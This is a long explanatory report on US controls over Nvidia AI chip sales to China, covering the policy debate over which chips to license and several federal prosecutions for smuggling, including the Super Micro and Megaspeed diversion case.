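Huang also weakened the idea that older chips are safe to sell. In arguing that Chinese manufacturing was good enough, he said that developers had trained most of today's models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Supporters of licensed sales therefore need a limit on quantity as well as quality, such as the January rule's cap of half of American sales.

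### How old or slow a chip should be

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, generally opposes the sales but has proposed the narrowest version of the policy. In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025, it proposed selling only chips that were at most marginally better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. The committee would also cap China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's.

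That cap might permit many sales or none, depending on how much computing power China already has. Patel cited estimates that China had about a tenth as much as the United States, which would already put it at the cap. Huang told him that the United States had 100 times as much as anywhere else, in which case China could increase its computing power tenfold before reaching the cap. Huang's figure fits poorly with his claim, in the same conversation, that China's computing power is "enormous". Officials would need a reliable count of Chinese, smuggled and rented chips before they could apply the cap.

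A second approach is to sell chips one generation behind the best American ones. The H200 qualified in December 2025, when Blackwell was Nvidia's current generation. This limit is easy to understand, but it rises whenever Nvidia releases a new generation, whether or not Chinese chips have improved. Once Vera Rubin is the current generation, the same reasoning would allow sales of Blackwell, which the administration still refuses to license.

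Nobody seems to argue for selling China nearly everything. Huang told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing", and in his statement to House members he accepted that national security required some boundaries, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But his condition that Americans get the best chips first, and get more of them, is looser than either of the other limits, because it would allow Nvidia to sell China the same chips a little later.

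### From the H20 to the H200

In July 2025 the administration described its limit on chip sales to China relative to both the best American chips and what China could build. Lutnick said the H20 was the fourth-best US chip and that the United States was not selling its best three. He also said he wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", according to Quartz. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", meaning an obsolete one, and said the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips, Lowe reports.

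Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), objected even to this, writing in a letter of 18 July that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei or other Chinese chipmakers could produce. Lutnick might have answered that this was intentional, since nobody in China would buy an American chip that was worse than a local one.

Five months later the limit rose to the much faster H200, which was already on the market when Lutnick spoke and ranked above the H20 by any measure. The H200 was also much more than a marginal improvement on Chinese chips. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of its performance.

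The official explanation changed less than the limit did. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in January 2026 that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The second phrase restates Lutnick's argument about addiction more politely. But BIS no longer mentioned a fourth-best chip or staying one step ahead of China, and instead listed conditions, including tests of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States.

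Kessler did not say which changes in technology he meant. Nvidia's newer products had left the H200 further behind the best American chips, and Chinese chips may have improved. The administration may also have needed a better chip to attract buyers whom Beijing had warned against the H20. Trade bargaining played a part in July, when Lutnick linked the H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio (2025), but BIS did not mention it in January.

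The argument from dependence supports selling the H20, the H200 and Blackwell, because a better chip attracts more developers, so it cannot determine where the limit should be. The limit has to come from a judgement about how much computing power China can safely have, and the administration has not published such a judgement.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, and neither proposes giving China the newest chips first. Much of their disagreement is about four questions.

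- Can the United States enforce a refusal to sell? Huang told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way, according to Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, had opened the hearing by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut", in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Licensed sales need enforcement too, because someone has to keep the H200s away from the Chinese army and stop Blackwell chips from following them.

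- How much would the chips add to what China has? Huang says China already has plenty of computing power, while Chinese developers say they are short of it. The answer depends on the output of Chinese factories and on how much computing power Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

- Do American sales slow Chinese chipmakers down? Huang says that the restrictions sped them up, which Pottinger doubts. It is hard to test this by comparing periods with and without sales, because Washington and Beijing have both kept changing their policies.

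- Does payment change the judgement? The government's share, first 15 and then 25 per cent, makes no difference to what a chip can do in a Chinese data centre. It could matter if the extra cost discouraged buyers, or if officials began to approve sales for the sake of the revenue. Kessler did not mention the money in his January statement, and Huang's argument would be the same without it.

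## Prosecutions for unlicensed shipments

By 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors had brought at least six criminal cases over AI chips bound for China. In the largest, *United States v. Liaw*, they charged another defendant that day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The other five involve less money and mostly small companies.

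### How a breach becomes a case

BIS has its own special agents, who work with the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Department's criminal investigators. BIS agents can check the details that exporters file with the government. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), by one of these agents, explains that exporters must report what they are sending and to whom if a shipment is worth $2,500 or more, or if the goods need a licence, whatever their value. Knowingly filing false details is itself a federal crime.

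BIS also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer abroad to see whether the company exists and has the goods. They can do this before BIS grants a licence or after delivery. If they find an empty office, they have a good lead, but the chips may already have been moved elsewhere.

BIS can detain a suspicious shipment that is still in the United States. The government can then ask a court for permanent ownership of the goods (forfeiture).

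BIS can also fine a company through an administrative process, without a criminal trial or proof that anyone meant to break the rules. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 BIS announced the maximum, $252 million, against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of it to China through a Korean subsidiary. In July 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department under a plea agreement. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal exports of semiconductor technology to China, and these two companies account for most of it.

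Neither case was about AI chips. Large fines work against companies like Applied Materials, which have a business to protect. Someone who sets up a company to smuggle chips can let it go bankrupt, so the threat of prison matters more.

Criminal cases go to federal prosecutors. Some begin with a complaint, an agent's sworn statement that a judge approves if it shows probable cause that someone committed a crime. Others begin with an indictment, which a grand jury approves. Both contain allegations, and the defendant is presumed innocent.

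### What prosecutors must prove

To convict someone under ECRA, prosecutors must show that the goods needed a licence, that there was none, and that the defendant exported the goods or tried or conspired to do so. These points are often easy to prove, because BIS classifies the chips and knows who has a licence. It is harder to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, so a trader who honestly believed that his chips were staying in Thailand has not committed this crime. The defendant need not have known which regulation he was breaking.

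Prosecutors look for evidence of concealment, such as false labels, invented customers and careless text messages. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the authorities continue to present wilful breaches as serious national security crimes rather than technical lapses.

A wilful breach of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The smuggling statute carries up to 10 years in prison. It covers anyone who knowingly sends goods out of the country in breach of any American law or regulation, and anyone who buys, hides or helps transport goods beforehand, knowing that they are to be exported illegally. Prosecutors can add money laundering charges, which carry up to 20 years.

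Some defendants face only the lesser charge. In the Houston investigation, prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle, although they accuse both of working with the same Hong Kong logistics company. Prosecutors have not publicly explained the difference, but it may reflect the evidence. Yuan allegedly discussed how to deceive BIS, which suggests that he knew about the licensing rules, while the allegations against Gong centre on false labels and paperwork, which fit the smuggling statute well. Prosecutors can also add charges after filing a complaint.

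Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Houston to smuggling, which carries a maximum of 10 years in prison, and to an export offence that carries five. Covering Katy News reports that he also agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return.

### Houston: Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, entered their pleas on 10 October 2025, and the government made the case public on 8 December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

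Fox's complaint against Yuan describes a Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from a large American technology company. The Houston company is evidently Hao Global, since the dates and the chips match. Shipping records show that chips from these purchases went to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

On 10 May 2025 agents who were already investigating the network learned of pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse, awaiting shipment to China. They went there two days later, one of them undercover, and saw people hiding the chips' origin with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. In export filings the smugglers described such goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". BIS detained the chips and moved them to a government-controlled warehouse, which then received many calls from strangers asking about them.

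The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One of the conspirators offered $1 million to get them back, but wanted someone to inspect them first. About two weeks later, the conspirators arranged for six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for Yuan. Yuan ran an IT company in Virginia that belonged to a larger firm in Beijing.

Fox alleges that Yuan agreed to stop the inspectors from saying that the chips were going to China, and then helped invent a story about the customer so that BIS would release the chips. Yuan's company also stored a separate batch of GPUs. When a contact from a Shenzhen company told one of Yuan's employees to put fake labels on these, Yuan said not to, because the labels could cause problems. The employee, who is now a cooperating witness, told agents that Yuan was worried about looking suspicious.

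Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly directed the workers who relabelled chips at several American warehouses. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December.

The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu's case involved $160 million of chips, which suggests that most of them got past the export controls.

On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The same day, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". The Wire China (2026) points out that many of them were H200s. The defendants still have no legal excuse, because the H200 needs a licence and they never had one, but Trump's decision makes it harder to argue that their exports did grave harm.

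### Tampa: a property company with no property

Prosecutors say that Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used Janford Realtor, a company they owned in Tampa, Florida, to buy GPUs and export them illegally. Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors also charged Brian Raymond, who allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama, and Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) dates the conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025.

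The indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The route ran from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). The group received more than $3.89 million from China by wire transfer.

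Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December 2026, in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, that a Tampa man who had used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty to export violations. Ho and Chen both lived in Tampa, but the description fits Ho better because he co-owned Janford.

### Two cases in Southern California

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28-year-old Chinese nationals, ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles. Agents arrested Yang in August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses them of knowingly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, including H100s, to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The company sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from others, including $1 million from a company in China in January 2024.

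A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a Los Angeles court on 16 January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). On 12 June a judge sentenced a Chinese national, apparently the same person, to a year and a day in prison (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The court, the charge and the value of the chips match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang.

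In a second, much larger case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, and charged him with conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Lui allegedly used false documents to send the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

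In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and arranged a shipment to Kuala Lumpur from Los Angeles. One of his alleged co-conspirators later told an official in Malaysia that a China-based buyer had received them.

Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI goes further in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), alleging that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. That would make the case more serious politically, but prosecutors do not have to prove it, because Lui would have needed a licence for any buyer in China.

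### An order that never shipped

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the name of companies in Thailand and send them on to China. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China.

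In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million towards the order. He then asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. In February, the chipmaker could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

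The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* quotes the group's text messages, which are strong evidence of a wilful breach. Kelly wrote in a sales pitch that he had customers in China, "a banned country for distribution". Less than half an hour later, Zheng told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", because it would attract the American government's attention. Zheng also assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

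No servers reached China, but defendants can be convicted of conspiracy even if the plan fails. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later.

### Where each case stands

The table gives the latest status of each defendant that the sources support, with its date.

| Defendants | Allegation | Plea | Conviction and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Both guilty, 10 October 2025 | Convicted on their pleas; the court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 |
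| Yuan, Houston | Conspiracy to violate ECRA | None as of December 2025 | None as of December 2025 |
| Gong, Houston | Conspiracy to smuggle | None as of December 2025 | None as of December 2025 |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | One guilty plea, probably Ho's, reported 8 December 2026 | No sentence reported with the plea |
| Geng and Yang, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars of chips, including H100s | One guilty plea, 16 January 2026, probably in this case | A year and a day for one defendant, 12 June 2026, probably in this case |
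| Lui, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | None as of 2 October 2026 | None as of 2 October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | Attempts to buy 750 and then 500 servers | None as of 25 March 2026 | None as of 25 March 2026 |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reviews five prosecutions, including the Liaw case, and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of them.

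### How the schemes came to light

A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. In the Thai case, a seller and a chipmaker became suspicious of an order. Payments that did not match the declared customers helped build the case against ALX. None of these public accounts describes a BIS end-use check uncovering a scheme.

Company checks can stop chips before export. In the Thai case, two companies blocked a $170 million order more than two years before anyone was arrested. But Hao Global got at least $60 million in chips from a large American company, which presumably had compliance staff too. Smugglers learn what such staff look for, and a buyer with a plausible website, a domestic address and the money to pay may look like any other small reseller.

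English signed the certificate but still planned to send servers to China. Licensed sales of the H200 also rely on certificates from exporters, so they could face the same problem. A false certificate still helps prosecutors prove that the signer knew the rules.

Prosecutions are slow compared with the useful life of a chip. A server that Lui allegedly shipped in January 2024 could have been running in China for 33 months before his arrest. In New Jersey and Tampa, agents caught some of the chips before export. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it will not recover chips that are already in China.

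### Sentences and the money involved

Ho faced five ECRA counts, three smuggling counts and ten money-laundering counts, with maximum terms that add up to 330 years. Judges rarely impose close to the total, because they consider the defendant's role and record and often let sentences for related crimes run at the same time.

The Los Angeles defendant was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Federal prisoners qualify for time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so a year and a day can mean less time in prison than exactly a year. With the full reduction, this defendant would serve about ten months.

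An older case brought a harsher punishment. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Yi-Chi Shih, a California engineer, was sentenced to 63 months in prison and fined $300,000 after a jury convicted him over exports of chips with military applications. The comparison is imperfect, since the jury also convicted Shih of mail fraud, and he owed restitution to the tax authorities. An associate who pleaded guilty to smuggling got probation. Defendants who lose at trial seem to be punished much more harshly than those who plead guilty, as happens with many federal crimes.

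Kelly told potential partners that they could make "millions of dollars in profits per order". Ten months in prison seems a modest deterrent compared with such profits, unless smugglers think they will probably be caught and lose the money too. A light sentence can still be worthwhile if the defendant helps agents find the people who paid him. Hsu has agreed to cooperate, and courts often postpone sentencing cooperating defendants until the other cases are over.

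### The buyers in China

All 13 people charged in these five cases have appeared in court or come into American custody. Agents were able to arrest Zheng even though he lives in Hong Kong. The Liaw case has a defendant at large, Steven Chang, who lives in Taiwan, according to EconoTimes.

The share of defendants out of reach is small, but it is a misleading measure of success because prosecutors tend to announce charges against people they can arrest. Fox lists five co-conspirators who worked for or had ties to companies in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Justice Department's announcement of the Houston case included no charges against any of them. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. If the buyers and their money stay there, they can hire another reseller in America after losing one.

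### What the cases say about total smuggling

The Houston and EarthMade cases alone involve about $460 million in chips and servers. That figure includes attempted exports and allegations not yet proved, but Hsu's guilty plea establishes that large-scale smuggling happened.

Court cases cannot show how much smuggling went undetected. If agents found half of all smuggling, $460 million in detected shipments would imply a total of $920 million, but if they found a twentieth, the total would be $9.2 billion. More prosecutions might mean more smuggling or only more agents looking for it. The cases also overrepresent schemes with someone in the United States to arrest. If a Malaysian company buys servers lawfully and later sends them to China, American investigators may have no suspect in the United States and few records to seize.

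In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes reviewed, the paperwork looked valid when the shipments left because chips sent to the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then require a licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would require a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Where that exemption does not apply, prosecutors could bring a case over an unlicensed shipment to Malaysia without having to prove that the chips were going on to China.

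## The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

*United States v. Liaw* involves about $2.5 billion in servers, more than the other five cases combined. The first defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to send its servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, while non-working replicas took their place in the warehouse.

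Prosecutors in New York unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026 and a superseding indictment, which replaces it, on 8 December. The second names Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and no jury has yet heard the case against the others. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed, Nvidia or Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the case.

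### How the servers allegedly reached China

The March indictment named three men. Liaw, who is 71, was a director of Super Micro and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a South-East Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro then allegedly believed that Company-1 was the end user because of false documents. A convincing local buyer was valuable because chip exports to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore generally did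 not need a licence at the time.

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports from the indictment that the servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, and the United States does not license any Blackwell chips for China.

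Company-1 bought a total of $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the servers the defendants diverted. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only amount they give is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025. That is about $170 million a week, seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years. The defendants may have been hurrying to act before the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was due to apply from 15 May 2025.

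### The replica servers

Company-1 had to be able to show inspectors the servers it had supposedly kept. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the dummies at a rented warehouse in August 2025.

The conspirators brought out some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

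A replica can pass an inspection in which people count boxes and compare serial numbers with a list. It should fail if an inspector picks a few servers at random, switches them on and reads each chip's identity electronically. This test is harder to do in a warehouse than in a data centre, because servers in a warehouse have no power or cooling.

Storing so many servers was suspicious, since AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage. At the EarthMade price of about $280,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 of them. A typical server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, so Company-1 would have needed roughly 90 megawatts to run them all, not counting cooling. A data centre of that size is hard to fake, and an auditor could ask the electricity supplier about it. The defendants seem to have expected such checks, because prosecutors say they helped produce false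 leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

It is less clear that the replicas fooled the government. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had lasted "over a year", according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so it began before 8 December 2025. The inspectors may already have suspected that they were looking at replicas. Either way, they came about seven months after the spring rush of shipments, too late to stop it.

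### Super Micro's compliance staff

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that Liaw also pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases to "speed up their compliance review".

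If this is true, the checks failed mainly because the staff were checking a sale that their own superiors wanted to hide. A compliance officer can refuse an unknown reseller much more easily than a founder who sits on the board and owns 2.6 per cent of the company.

Liaw had left the company once before, resigning all his posts in 2018 after an investigation by the board's audit committee, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. He came back as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. In October 2024, during the period of the alleged scheme, Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A special committee of the board later found no evidence of fraud. These accounting disputes did not involve exports, but they gave Super Micro's suppliers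 a reason to be cautious about its internal controls.

Super Micro says the defendants deceived it. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun, and has since cut ties with all three. Its independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Prosecutors partly support the company's account, since they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. But Super Micro was paid for the servers, and Liaw was one of its most senior officers, so it is reasonable to ask whether others there knew.

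### Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

The December indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen who owns several companies. The Justice Department says one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, organised their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who had ordered them. They say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

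Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the new allegations. Inquisitr produces its articles with AI tools, so these details are less reliable than those in the government's announcements.

In late February 2025, according to this account, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed, which could not pass its compliance checks. Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Around 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July, a month after Nvidia had also stopped supplying Megaspeed, he urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly.

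The message about the Japanese company is the most damaging, because it suggests that Liaw knew his employer had refused the customer and was looking for a way around the refusal. Breaking company policy is not a crime under ECRA, though, so prosecutors still have to prove that he knew the servers would go to China unlawfully. Any eager salesman could have sent the thanks and the request for a quick order, so they help the prosecution only alongside other evidence of what he knew.

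Megaspeed is probably not Company-1. Sun said Megaspeed was not a Super Micro customer, whereas Company-1 was a very large customer and was still receiving servers in April and May. If they are different companies, the defendants allegedly used at least two routes, and stopping one buyer would not have stopped the other.

### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's trial

Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California on 19 March. A court released Liaw on bail, while Sun stayed in custody to await a hearing, as Scannell reported for CNN. On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracy charges he had faced since March and to a fourth charge concerning obstruction of justice. The December indictment does not list him as a defendant, presumably because he had already pleaded guilty.

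| Defendant | Plea | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Not guilty | Awaiting trial |
| Chang | None | At large |
| Shao | None | At large, believed to be in China |
| Sun | Guilty, 8 October 2026 | Convicted on his plea |

Sun's plea establishes that he conspired with someone to break the export rules, but not that Liaw or Chang took part. American judges generally tell juries not to treat one defendant's guilty plea as evidence against another. Sun could be a powerful witness if he testified, because he allegedly dealt with both Liaw and the replicas. His lawyer declined to comment on the plea.

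Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The court postponed it after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce material useful to the defence. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that Super Micro is a suspect. The new allegations about Megaspeed could delay the trial again.

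### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed rents out computing power, so it had an ordinary reason to buy large numbers of AI servers. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, led it until 2025. A New York Times headline in October 2025 described its purchases as "billions in sales." Prosecutors say Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia's chips to China, according to KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting its own inquiry.

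The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible diversion in 2024. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June 2025, at least five months after the investigation began and about four months after Super Micro's hold. Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to a headline about Huang's testimony that appears in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is a good reason to stop selling to a customer, and it suggests that Nvidia, or someone acting for it, was trying to look at Megaspeed's equipment.

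Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that ownership was not the reason. He remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego suggested that Alice Huang's holding company had directly owned Megaspeed since March 2023, and Jensen Huang said he had never heard of that company. Megaspeed's ownership matters because a seller would have needed a licence to supply it with chips, even in Singapore, if its parent had its headquarters in China.

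Singapore's authorities detained Alice Huang. Jensen Huang testified that he continued the relationship after he learned of her detention and after Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. The American indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, but it mentions several times an "Owner-1" whose details seem to fit her.

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after the affair became public. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nothing in the affair shows that he knew of any diversion, and he testified that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. He also said that he first learned from a recent newspaper article that she might have links to Chinese intelligence.

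Huang's testimony on diversion is less clear. The Associated Press has described it in two ways. In the version that KSL carried, Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. In Gulf News's version, he said Nvidia had found no evidence that it had. The second claim is weaker, because a company may find no evidence if it has not looked hard. In his opening statement, Huang denied only that Nvidia had *knowingly* sold to companies that diverted its chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He promised to "get to the bottom" of what Megaspeed and its affiliates had done. Five days later, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

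### What a chipmaker must know about its customers

BIS guidance lets an exporter rely on what a customer says if there are no red flags. If there is one, the exporter has to ask questions and hold the sale until it has a satisfactory answer. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The EAR also prohibit selling or servicing a controlled item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to.

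These duties are harder to apply when the chipmaker does not deal with the final user. Oreskovic reports that Huang told senators diversion was difficult for Nvidia to control because it probably happened with a "customer's customer's customer". That describes Company-1 fairly well, since Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which supplied Company-1, which allegedly supplied buyers in China. If colleagues were giving Super Micro's own compliance staff false documents, Nvidia would have struggled to learn more from those staff.

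Huang's phrase describes Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia was much closer to the user than the phrase suggests. Huang said he had met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, at a dinner that Nvidia gave in South-East Asia for new cloud customers it was working with. Nvidia may still have sold to Megaspeed through server makers, but it knew the company and its head, and it could evidently stop the supply when it chose to.

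The $170 million Thai order is another counterexample, since it fell through when a chipmaker could not verify the buyer. A chipmaker can evidently check beyond its direct customer, at least when a single large order attracts attention. But it would have to do the same for thousands of orders, and some buyers would have better cover stories than the Thai one.

A more basic weakness of a no-sell list is that it blocks sales only to the buyers it names. According to prosecutors, Shao placed orders through his own companies and Liaw sought help from a Japanese one, so these orders would not have come from Megaspeed. To catch such orders, a seller has to ask who is paying, who owns the buyer and where the servers will run.

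Nvidia could also look for its chips after the sale. It said in March that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called diversion "a losing proposition across the board". Losing support is presumably a nuisance for Chinese users, but the demand that prosecutors describe suggests that many will accept it. Nvidia's financial incentive to prevent diversion is mixed. It earns the same from a chip whether Company-1 uses it or sends it to China, but a scandal can lose it political support and licences for other sales.

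Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement. Senators have raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. The most useful records would be those from before June 2025 that show what Nvidia's staff had written about Megaspeed and how many chips the company kept supplying after their first doubts.

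## Overseas subsidiaries, rented computing and the limits of inspection

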